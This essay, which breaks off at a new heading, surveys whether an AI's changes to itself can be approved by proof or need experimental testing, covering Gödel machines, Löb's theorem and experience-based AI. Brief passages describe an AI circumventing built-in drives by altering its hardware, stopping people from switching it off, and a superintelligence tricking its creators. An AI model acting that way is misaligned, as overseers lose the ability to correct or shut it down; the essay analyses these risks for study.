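# Whether an AI's changes to itself must be tested by experience or can rest on reasoning alone

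## What does it mean to gate self-modification on experience?

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own code, its weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training), its training process or the software around it. For example, an agent might edit its own standing instructions, or a model might rewrite part of the program used for its next round of training. Some changes help, some do nothing and some do damage. A candidate change is a proposed self-modification, and the gate is the rule for deciding whether to keep it.

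People disagree about what evidence a gate should require before an AI changes itself. Some think only results from outside the system's reasoning can show that a change is an improvement, so somebody has to run the experiment, collect the data or use the new version. Others think an AI with good enough internal reasoning can skip much of that testing. Internal reasoning here means computation over information the system already has, with no new results from outside.

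Whether an AI must test changes to itself by experience matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version of an AI helps make the next improvement. It therefore also matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A takeoff counts as rapid if it lasts months or less. If reasoning alone is enough to approve each change, the AI can improve as fast as computers can reason, but faster reasoning does not shorten the wait for any experiments it must run first.

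### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design the later machines, and he declined to guess on what principles they would work.

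Good's argument depends heavily on the premise that designing a machine is an intellectual activity. Design is partly intellectual, but engineers also build prototypes and watch them fail, and Good doesn't explain how a machine would find out that its new design was better. If it could find out by thinking alone, his conclusion follows much as he drew it. An intelligence explosion is still possible if the machine needs trials, but the trials would partly determine how fast it happens.

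Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, turned the idea into something closer to an engineering proposal. He described a "seed AI" designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He used the term "weak self-improvement" for processes like human culture, where knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire but people's brains stay the same. A seed AI would be capable of "strong self-improvement" because its changes would improve the system that makes them.

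He was more cautious about the early stages than the phrase "intelligence explosion" might suggest. He thought a young seed AI would be a poor programmer and would have to work on small parts of itself, with "simple and clear-cut performance metrics supplied by the programmers". Those metrics would act as a gate that humans control. He also repeated that an AI able to invent new algorithms would not necessarily invent better ones. He objected to evolutionary search because its individual steps are unintelligent. That objection concerns how candidate changes are generated and leaves open how anyone should check them.

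Usage has varied since. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed several types of self-improving software and analysed their computational limits. Journalists now often define the term much more strictly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. The wider sense suits a question about gates better, because an improvement loop needs a gate whether or not people take part in it.

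In that wider sense the loop is already running, with people directing it. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) describes engineers who direct and review while Claude, the company's AI model, writes much of the code. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation. According to passages reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the investigators heard that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people and much less through fully autonomous work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement carried in ETV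 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR concludes AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can check little of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Four kinds of evidence

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes a technical paper's remark that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Gates differ in where that signal comes from. Software companies already use four sources: a type checker proves that certain errors cannot occur, a colleague reads the new code and gives an opinion, a test suite runs the code, and a release to one per cent of customers shows what happens in use.

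A proof is the most internal of these gates. It establishes that a change has a stated property in every case its assumptions cover, including cases nobody will ever run. But somebody must first define that property exactly, and nobody knows how to do that for "makes the system more intelligent". The Gödel machine is a theoretical design that relies on this gate alone, accepting only changes it has proved useful.

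Relying on the system's own judgement is much less demanding. A model reads the candidate change, or compares answers from the old and new versions, and forms an opinion. This works on almost anything and takes few resources, but the judge may share the faults of what it is judging. A model with a false belief about how training works, for example, will tend to approve changes built on that belief. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of this sort to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The analogy fits a loop that relies on opinions better than one that runs experiments, because each experiment brings in a result that the system did not choose.

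A computational experiment is a test run on computers, such as training a small model or setting an agent to work on a set of tasks. Its strength and weakness both lie in how it is scored. Salvaggio acknowledges that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces a model's output when a program can confirm the answer, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics. But he adds that progress on tasks a program can mark does not show progress on the other abilities that self-improvement would need. This seems true of gates generally. A gate that scores coding tasks will keep changes that help with coding tasks, but the effects of those changes on other tasks are unknown until someone tests them.

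Outside data are observations from beyond the developer's computers, such as laboratory results, users' behaviour and recorded expert work. They are often the slowest evidence to get, but they can show that a test score no longer reflects what people want from the system, which developers could not learn by rerunning the same test.

These categories overlap. Running a benchmark whose answer key came from human experts is a new computational experiment, but it relies on old outside data. Reasoning and experiment can also overlap. If an AI works out the result of a training run by following every step of the arithmetic, it has carried out the training run. Reasoning replaces an experiment only when it reaches the answer with less work than the experiment would take.

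Most practical gates combine several kinds of evidence, starting with the easiest to obtain. Suppose a system thinks of a thousand candidate changes, discards 950 on reflection, tries the other 50 on small models and sends the best three to users. It gated the three changes it kept on experience, but it rejected the 950 by reasoning alone. Better reasoning can greatly reduce the number of tests without eliminating them, and much of the disagreement is about how far that reduction can go.

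Someone also has to choose the test. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents could do the engineering, but according to the study they did poorly at other tasks, including "deciding what evidence would settle a research question". An agent with that weakness can use a gate that people have designed but would struggle to design one itself.

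### Two meanings of "real-world experience"

The phrase "real-world experience" covers both computational experiments and outside data, and people who use it often do not say which they mean. A training run is experience in one sense, because nobody knew the result until the machine produced it, but it involved nothing outside the data centre.

The difference matters because the two kinds of test get faster in different ways. A developer who wants to run more computational experiments can buy more chips, run trials in parallel or find a smaller model that gives the same result. Testing whether a drug works in patients, or whether customers still trust an assistant after six months of use, means waiting for the drug to take effect or the six months to pass. More computing power may reduce the number of such trials without making each one much shorter.

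If one person says that self-improvement must wait for experience and another replies that an AI could run a million experiments in its own data centre, both can be correct. The second person agrees that tests are necessary and denies only that they must involve the outside world.

What counts as outside data also depends on where the AI's "self" ends, a question Salvaggio presses. A training run on the developer's cluster is an outside event if the AI is only its weights, but an internal one if the AI is the whole automated laboratory, including the cluster. Counting data as outside only if it comes from beyond the developer's computers avoids most of this problem, because a user's complaint is outside under either definition.

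### A sorting routine and a training mix

Two candidate changes show how much depends on what is being changed.

Suppose an AI's code sorts lists with insertion sort, which takes items one at a time and slides each into its place among those already sorted. The AI proposes replacing it with merge sort, which cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, then combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their front items. A list of one item is already in order. If both halves are in order, the smaller front item is always the smallest one left, so the combined list comes out in order with nothing lost or added. By induction, this holds for lists of every length. If merge sort takes from the left half whenever two items tie, it also keeps equal items in their original order, as insertion sort does, so the two routines return the same output for every input.

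Counting comparisons shows how much work merge sort saves over insertion sort. In the worst case, insertion sort makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons on a list of $n$ items, while merge sort needs at most about $n \log_2 n$. For a million items, that is roughly 500 billion comparisons against 20 million. Testing could not establish that the two algorithms are equivalent as firmly as reasoning can, since there are more possible lists than anyone could try.

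Even here, experience plays a small role, because the number of comparisons doesn't fully determine the running time. Insertion sort is often faster on short lists because it has less overhead, and the exact length at which it stops being faster depends on the chip. A proof could cover this too if it started from an exact model of the hardware, but measuring the running time is easier.

Suppose a developer proposes to raise the share of computer code in a language model's training text from 10 to 20 per cent, at the expense of ordinary web pages. The new version can't be tested by whether its output matches the old one's, because the change is meant to make the model behave differently. It might reason better and write worse. The outcome depends on how billions of weights shift during training, and nobody has a theory that predicts it exactly. The developer can train small models on both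 mixes and choose the mix that does better, but that mix may not do better at full size.

In this second case, the developer may already have all the relevant facts. The training code, the text and the random starting values are on its disks, and together with the details of the hardware they determine the trained model, just as the definition of pi determines its millionth digit. Mathematicians have shortcuts for calculating pi, but the only known way to get the exact result of a training run is to do the run. A better theory of training would provide some shortcuts, and hopes for self-improvement by reasoning depend heavily on how good such a theory could become.

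Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in his list of stages for an AI's understanding of code. At the first stage, the AI rewrites code without changing the algorithm, as an optimising compiler does. At the next, it understands what a piece of code is for and can substitute another method that serves the same purpose, as in the sorting change. Only after that can it "invent and test new algorithms" against some measure of usefulness. He thought little of compiler-style gains, which make a program faster but no better organised. If he was right, the changes that are easiest to prove also add least to intelligence. But speed may matter more than this suggests, because a routine that runs twice as fast frees computing power for more experiments, which can find changes that no proof would identify.

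### The verification, information and pace claims

Someone who says that AI must learn from experience may be making any of three claims. The verification claim is that a system cannot know a change is an improvement without testing it. The information claim is that reasoning cannot supply facts about the world that are missing from the system's data. The pace claim is that the time and cost of tests set the speed of self-improvement. People often make these claims together, and evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for all three.

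The verification claim is false if it covers every possible change, as the sorting routine shows. The version worth debating covers only the changes that matter most to an AI's abilities. The training mix suggests that many of those do need a test at present. It also shows that the verification claim can hold where the information claim doesn't apply, because the developer has every relevant fact and must still run the experiment.

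The verification claim can also fail while the information claim holds. Suppose someone found an exact theory of training that took little compute to apply. An AI could then accept or reject changes to its training mix by calculation, at least for any goal it could state precisely, so the verification claim would fail for those changes. The information claim would still hold, because the AI could not deduce the yield of a chemical reaction that nobody had run if its data didn't determine the answer.

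Neither claim is about how long anything takes. A system that has to test every change might still improve very quickly if each test takes a minute and thousands can run at once. The supply of good ideas or the construction of new chips would then limit its progress. Missing facts need not slow it much either, provided they affect few of its planned changes or people already using the system steadily supply them.

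Tests set the pace only if they take up a large part of the generation time, which is the time one full round of the self-improvement loop takes. Suppose each round takes three weeks to devise a change and one week to test it. An AI that devises changes instantly makes the loop four times as fast, and further gains then have to come from shorter tests or from more improvement per round. Tests can set the pace even if the verification and information claims are both false. An AI might know, by sound reasoning from data it already has, that a change is safe and useful, but if its developers can't check the reasoning and insist on a month's trial, the round still takes at least a month.

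## Can an AI prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

An AI can prove that some changes to itself are improvements, such as replacing insertion sort with merge sort. A Gödel machine would require such a proof for every change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described it as a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that approves rewrites, as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical sentences that refer to themselves. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, but it is a detailed version of the idea that an AI can use reasoning to decide which changes to make to itself, so it is useful for studying that idea's limits.

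### How the Gödel machine works

The machine begins with two programs. One interacts with the world and can use any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine. The machine can rewrite both programs.

A proof needs premises, so the programmers give the proof searcher a set of axioms:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one time step to the next.
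- Initial state axioms describe the machine's own starting code. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond to what the machine does. They might state that the world follows one of a given set of probability distributions, without stating which.
- Reward and utility axioms define the costs of computing and acting, and the goal.

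The searcher also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. A typical goal is to maximise the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's current state, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $t$ is the present time, $T$ is the end of its life and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$. $E_\mu$ is the expected value under the probability distribution $\mu$ that governs the environment. The utility function accounts for the resources that computation uses, so a long search for a proof lowers utility.

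The proof searcher runs small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. They build a proof one line at a time, mostly by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines. No instruction can add a line that doesn't follow, so a bad proof technique wastes time but can't produce an invalid proof. One instruction copies part of the machine's current memory into the proof as a fact, and that memory may include inputs from the outside world. Schmidhuber allows this because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

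A proof technique also writes a candidate change. The search succeeds if it proves what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem about that change:

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)$$

A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A candidate rewrite must therefore be worth more than continuing to search, which is harder than beating the current code. The switch is set for time $t_1$, slightly in the future, because checking the theorem takes time. If the machine can still switch at $t_1$, it waits until then and hands control to the new program, which may rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

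Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket. But it can prove that leaving now is better than thinking further, so it adopts that small change and leaves the details for later.

### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes in this way is globally optimal. The option of not switching includes all the rewrites that the searcher would find later. If one of them were worth waiting for, not switching would have the higher utility and the target theorem would be false. So if the machine has proved the target theorem, and its axioms are sound, no such rewrite exists.

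This result is weaker than the phrase suggests, because it is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the machine's resources and the proof searcher it starts with. The theorem does not rule out a far better program that this searcher would never find. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict each other. They also have to be true, because consistent axioms can still describe the world incorrectly.

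The result covers later changes too. Since the utility function runs to the end of the machine's life, a proof that a rewrite is useful must account for everything the rewritten machine will do, including further rewrites. The machine can change its goal, but only if the new goal is better according to the old one.

Schmidhuber also has a good argument for preferring proof to testing. A program's value is the total reward it brings over the machine's lifetime, so a full test would take that whole lifetime and leave no time to use the result. A proof might predict the outcome in a tiny fraction of that time. He aims to replace slow tests with "much faster proofs of predictable test outcomes" whenever possible. How much this helps depends on how many outcomes can be predicted from the axioms and how much computation that takes.

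### The cost of proof and undecidable cases

The proof searcher gives more of its time to shorter proof techniques. If the programming language has $K$ instructions, a technique that is $l$ instructions long gets about $K^{-l}$ of the total time. If that technique needs $f$ steps to produce its proof, the searcher therefore takes roughly $f \times K^l$ steps to reach it. Schmidhuber shows that this is optimal in a sense computer scientists often use, which ignores constant factors and considers only how the number of steps grows on harder problems.

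The constant factor is enormous. Suppose the language has ten instructions and the right technique is 20 instructions long and takes a million steps. The search then needs about $10^{26}$ steps, which would take three years on a computer that does a billion billion steps a second. If the technique is 30 instructions long, the same computer needs about 30 billion years. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite its proof searcher to remove such slowdowns, but it has to find the first useful rewrite with the slow searcher. He leaves open which theorems the programmers should supply at the start to make this quicker.

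This seems to be the limit that better AI could relax most. A system with good mathematical intuition could guess promising proofs instead of trying techniques in order of length, and wrong guesses would do no harm because the machine checks every line.

Undecidability is a different sort of limit, because no amount of skill removes it. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, a candidate change could run any program $Q$ and then do something harmful if $Q$ ever finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether such a change was harmless could also tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no procedure can do.

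An AI can still prove things about a particular program, as with merge sort. A Gödel machine ignores any change it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber adds that theorems about infinitely many cases matter little to a machine that will meet a limited number of events in its limited lifetime. That's fair, but the limited problem, though no longer impossible, still takes a lot of computation. The machine can find out what a deterministic program does over a limited period by running it, but that is a computational experiment.

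He also plays down the loss from unprovable improvements. If no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, he writes, "then humans cannot do much either". But people can try the change and keep it if it works, which is how developers choose a training mix today. A machine that requires proof rejects every change that lacks one, however good, unless it can prove that trying the change is worthwhile.

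### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose an AI wants to replace itself with a successor that also acts on proofs. It can't list in advance everything the successor will prove, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms and rules as the AI, the AI needs this assurance about its own reasoning, and Löb's theorem severely limits the assurance it can have.

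*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for any system at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if this system can prove $X$, then $X$ is true", it can also prove $X$. A system that could prove this implication for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including $0 = 1$.

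*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to self-referential sentences and three ordinary rules. First, if the system proves $A$, it also proves $\Box A$, the statement that $A$ is provable. Second, $\Box(A \to B)$ and $\Box A$ together imply $\Box B$. Third, $\Box A$ implies $\Box\Box A$. The derivation goes as follows.

1. Construct a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to $\Box L \to X$.
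2. If $L$ is provable, then $\Box L \to X$ is provable, and so is $\Box L$. It follows that $X$ is provable. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box X$.
3. Suppose the system also proves $\Box X \to X$. Combining this with step 2, it proves $\Box L \to X$.
4. But $\Box L \to X$ is equivalent to $L$. The system has therefore proved $L$, and so it proves $\Box L$.
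5. From steps 3 and 4, it proves $X$.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised the problem for self-modifying AI in 2013. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their set-up as a sequence of agents, each of which must prove that creating the next one achieves a goal. An agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine rewriting its own code faces the same problem, because it can't affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. One response would be to restrict which parts of its code the machine may rewrite.

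The difficulty seems to affect even one of Schmidhuber's easy cases, a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner is valuable if the rewrites they justify are good. To be sure of that in advance, the machine would have to trust proofs it hasn't yet found.

Partial solutions exist. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the contradiction, and offers two that avoid it. These results show that Löb's theorem does not rule out every form of justified trust, but they are still a long way from a practical method for approving a new version of a large AI system.

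Löb's theorem has no bearing on many useful proofs. An AI can prove that a particular successor sorts lists correctly without proving that the successor's reasoning is sound in general. A developer can also test a successor on a thousand tasks, which requires no soundness proof. Testing gives weaker evidence than a proof, but it works even for successors that nobody knows how to prove anything about.

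### Where the axioms come from

A Gödel machine can have complete axioms for its hardware and code because people designed both. Its environment is harder to describe completely. Schmidhuber allows a wide range of assumptions about it, from a world that could follow any computable probability distribution to one that is fully predictable. Under broad assumptions, the machine can prove little about the results of a particular change. Narrower assumptions allow stronger proofs but are more likely to be false, in which case the proofs may not apply to the real world.

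An AI choosing between 10 and 20 per cent code in a training mix could prove that 20 per cent has the higher expected score, if its axioms give probabilities for how well the model will do with each mix. The proof could contain no mistakes and 20 per cent could still be the worse choice, because somebody guessed the probabilities. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes this objection to all agents that rely on proof. It argues that such agents must assume prior probabilities for what they will observe, and that because these are arbitrary, their proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This seems right about the conclusions, but a proof still removes errors between the premises and the conclusion, which matters when the reasoning is long.

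Schmidhuber's Gödel machine draws on experience, because its inputs enter its proofs as facts. It might also prove that it should change its behaviour to run experiments and learn more about its environment. Such an experiment can have positive expected value even if the result shows that nothing should change. The machine is therefore consistent with the information claim. It conflicts with the verification claim, since it can accept a change before anyone has tried it. But it proves only that the change improves expected utility under its assumptions, and those assumptions have to come from experience at some point if they are to match the real world.

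A proof that a change is an improvement also assumes that the system has the right goal. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) ask what happens if a system optimises itself perfectly for a flawed utility function. A proof that a change increases utility offers no protection against such a flaw, however long or careful the proof is.

### What proofs can deliver

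Within these limits, an AI can still prove equivalences and bounds on the number of steps, as with merge sort. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives examples simple enough to check by hand.

One example concerns circuits made only of XOR, an operation on two true-or-false values that returns true when exactly one of them is true. Testing whether two such circuits always agree could mean trying every combination of inputs, about 18 billion billion for 64 inputs. But the output of an XOR circuit depends only on which inputs count towards it an odd number of times. An AI can list those inputs for each circuit and compare the two lists, which takes very little time and covers every combination.

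Lu's main experiment uses a program that repairs other small programs. Each program to be repaired is a tree that takes true-or-false inputs at the bottom and combines two values at each junction with AND, OR or XOR. At first the repairer may change only the lowest junctions, and the top junction stays AND. Suppose there are four inputs, and the repaired program should return true if the first two are both true or the last two are both true. When the first two are true and the last two are false, it should return true. But AND, OR and XOR all return false when given two false values, so the right half of the tree, which receives the last two inputs, returns false, and the AND at the top makes the whole result false. The repairer can't succeed, however long it searches, unless someone lets it change the top junction to OR.

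Lu separates two kinds of improvement that are easy to confuse on a benchmark. A system may get better at finding solutions that were always open to it, or it may become able to produce solutions that were previously impossible. To prove the second, someone has to show that the new version can solve a task and that no solution was available to the old version, which a higher score doesn't establish.

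The experiment also compared two ways of searching for a repair. The simpler method tries candidates in a fixed order. The other records each input on which a candidate failed and skips later candidates that would fail on it too. Lu proves that the second method never skips a correct program and never needs more verifier checks than the simpler one. The proof doesn't establish how many checks the second method saves, so Lu ran both methods in 36,864 paired trials. With eight inputs and all junctions open to change, the second method reduced the average number of checks from 1,094 to 10.42. Both methods could reach the same 2,187 target programs. The saving in total computing was smaller, because the second method still has to examine the candidates it skips. Researchers often use a proof to show that a change can't make things worse by some measure, and an experiment to find out how much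 it helps.

In another of Lu's examples, a function should return an item from a three-item list, or a default value if the requested position doesn't exist. A partial repair passes four tests but returns an item for position −1, where it should return the default. Checking all eight positions in the specification catches the error. A complete check like this is as good as a proof, and it is easy for a function this small. But nobody has a specification for most of what people want from a language model.

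Lu's framework can describe a system that modifies itself within fixed rules, but Lu doesn't claim to have a general test of which modifications are safe to admit. Someone still has to prove separately that every permitted version gives only correct answers, and checking the form of the code isn't enough. Lu also treats success in deployment as a separate question. Statistical guarantees can limit the error from testing on a small sample, but they can't show that the test measures the right thing. The experiment involved no neural network, so it provides little evidence about how often such proofs will be available for changes to real AI systems.

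### Testing changes through experience

Thirteen years after he introduced the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber co-authored *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, which recommends a very different way to decide whether an AI should accept a change to itself. The paper appeared in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016). It begins by arguing that a proof shows a system will serve its purpose if the current assumptions hold, but that assumptions about anything as complex as the real world will be inaccurate. Steunebrink made the same point to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. He added that nobody can foresee all the environments an agent will meet, and that an agent won't have the time, energy or inputs to do the optimal thing.

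The three researchers propose a class of systems called experience-based AI, or EXPAI. They think that work on self-improvement has concentrated on whether a system can prove that a given change is good, and has neglected where good changes come from. An EXPAI system starts from a small "seed" and grows by adding granules, very small pieces of knowledge that still have some internal structure. It can chain granules together and arrange them in hierarchies. It uses them to predict what will happen and to work out which action would bring about a desired result.

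In the conference slides *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) says that the changes a system makes to itself should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. Suppose a kitchen robot notices that thin cups break in its grip. It adds a small rule for holding thin cups more gently and keeps its general rule for gripping. It tries the new rule in simulation, then uses it cautiously. If fewer cups break, the new rule's rating rises and the robot relies on it more. If cups start slipping, the rating falls and the robot goes back to the general rule.

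According to Steunebrink, the system needs no proofs, or even reasoning, about its self-modifications. It has a "backward-looking 'proof'", a record of how each change has turned out. But the design also calls for simulation before the system commits to an action, so the system still uses internal reasoning, although experience determines what it keeps.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber had worked on a similar method, the success-story algorithm, which let a learner modify itself and periodically undid changes that had not led to faster reward. In 2003 he considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measuring past success does not necessarily encourage the best changes. That criticism also applies to EXPAI. A good rating shows that a granule has worked so far in the situations the system has met. It doesn't show how the granule would handle a situation that comes up once in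 ten years, and a week of ratings can't measure effects over a lifetime. Undoing a change also doesn't repair the damage it caused, such as a cup broken by the robot's new grip.

Small, additive changes make mistakes easier to contain. If a system changes one granule at a time, it has a good chance of finding the one that caused a problem, though granules that work well separately may interact badly. The approach is harder to apply to a change such as a new training mix, which alters billions of weights at once. A developer can go back to the old model, but can't easily remove only the harmful part of the change. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, also drops the requirement of proof and tests modified versions of itself on benchmarks.

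The experience that tests an EXPAI system's changes to itself includes teaching, and the system's safety depends heavily on that teaching. The designers would build in drives that the system can't delete, but Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber accept that careful programming can't stop a system from getting round them, for example by altering its own hardware. They therefore want a "test theory", a way to measure how well a system understands its constraints. Steunebrink thinks teachers must finish this work before the AI becomes powerful enough to stop people from switching it off.

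One system of the EXPAI kind, AERA, already existed. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), an earlier paper with the same title as the slides, describes it as a machine that gets better at pursuing goals in loosely specified situations by building models of itself and its environment as it works. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber call AERA a proof of concept and cite a 2014 paper about a system acquiring natural language autonomously. They expected better versions to replace AERA. The Future of Life Institute also backed the project. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, lists a recommended grant of $196,650.

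The 2016 paper only "build[s] towards" a test theory. AERA improved by accumulating better models of its tasks and surroundings. This is real self-improvement, but much less than Good had imagined.

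## How far can reasoning go without new data?

A system that judges its changes by experience, as Steunebrink and his colleagues recommended, has to wait for results. It would need fewer results if it could learn more from the data it already had. Two essays from 2008 took opposite views of how much more a system could learn from existing data. Both drew their examples mainly from physics and biology, where thinking is easier to distinguish from experimenting than it is in AI research.

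### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *Thinkism* (2008) against the belief that a mind can solve any problem by thinking about it intelligently enough. He was responding to a forecast from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. In the forecast, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, then takes a few more hours to work out how artificial proteins fold. It orders proteins by email, and two days later they assemble themselves into a tiny machine.

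Kelly accepts that people will probably build such an AI and that it would speed up science, but he thinks it would still have to wait for experiments. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the scientific literature, because it doesn't contain enough of the right data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that no AI could design a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments.

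The collider is a good example of the information claim. If two theories make the same predictions for every recorded collision and differ only at higher energies, reasoning about the records can't show which is right. A cell's slow metabolism supports the pace claim because it limits how quickly results arrive. Fusion is a weaker example. Physicists already know the equations that govern the hot gas in a reactor, and much of the difficulty is calculating what those equations imply for a particular machine. Better reasoning would help with that, but engineers would still have to find out how the reactor's walls hold up over years of use.

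One reply is that the AI could run simulations. Kelly agrees that a simulated cell could run much faster than a real one, but says people must check the simulation against real cells, which don't speed up. He is right about anything new: someone has to take a drug for thirty years to check what a simulation predicts about taking it that long, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. But researchers can check a simulation of ordinary ageing against the medical records of people who have already grown old.

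Some systems are hard to predict even with a perfect model. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until they change the outcome completely. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* says a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed, but could not recover the large amount of information that chaos makes unpredictable.

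### Yudkowsky's alien message

Four months before Kelly's essay, Yudkowsky (2008) used a short story, *That Alien Message*, to argue that people use only a tiny part of what their data imply. In the story, the average IQ is 140, and stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second. People on Earth read the changes as binary digits, which form groups of 32. After 512 groups the message begins to roughly repeat itself, which suggests a grid. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when the stars have sent about four million bits, or half a megabyte.

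After years of work two theories remain. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, the other as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits the first theory if the objects have moved slightly, and it looks nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. From this grid and the ones that follow, physicists work out much of the physics of the alien senders' world. The aliens turn out to be slow and not very bright, and humanity eventually tricks them into building machines for it. In the story, the humans represent a superintelligent AI and the aliens represent us.

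Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He also makes the bolder claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what data can reveal. On average, one more bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining probability. A repeated message adds nothing, and a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. But he objects to the assumption that human scientists come close to these limits. To show how far away the limits are, he uses Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight and updates them all as data arrive. The method needs infinite computing power, and he says he would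 bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come close to using its data efficiently.

The story makes a good case that small amounts of data can support large conclusions, but the conclusions in it also depend heavily on new data. After years of thought, the best minds on Earth have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, and the first 128 bits of the second grid clearly favour one of them. The third grid forces a major change to the leading equations.

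The story also includes a way to test theories without collecting new data. Now and then, someone shows bright students only the first 32 rows of a grid and checks how well their theories predict the other 224. AI developers do much the same when they keep part of their data out of training and test the model on it. An AI can use this method to check whether its theory holds for more cases of the kind it already has, but it learns little about cases unlike any in the data.

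In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued that the falling-apple claim is wrong or at least misleading. The first few frames would rule out many possible worlds, but later frames would add less and less. Once an AI has worked out that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, the 21st frame adds little to the first 20.

The frames also provide no good evidence that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together, which if anything counts against Newton's theory. The attraction between two small apples half a metre apart is about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Other explanations fit the webcam frames just as well. The camera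 might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force.

Yudkowsky claimed only that an AI would be considering general relativity after three frames of video, perhaps not as its leading theory. That is easier to defend than the claim that the AI could establish the theory from those frames. But an AI deciding whether to change itself has to choose among candidate changes, so having the best one on its list isn't enough. Titotal's argument suggests that choosing will often require an observation designed for the purpose.

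### What computation can add

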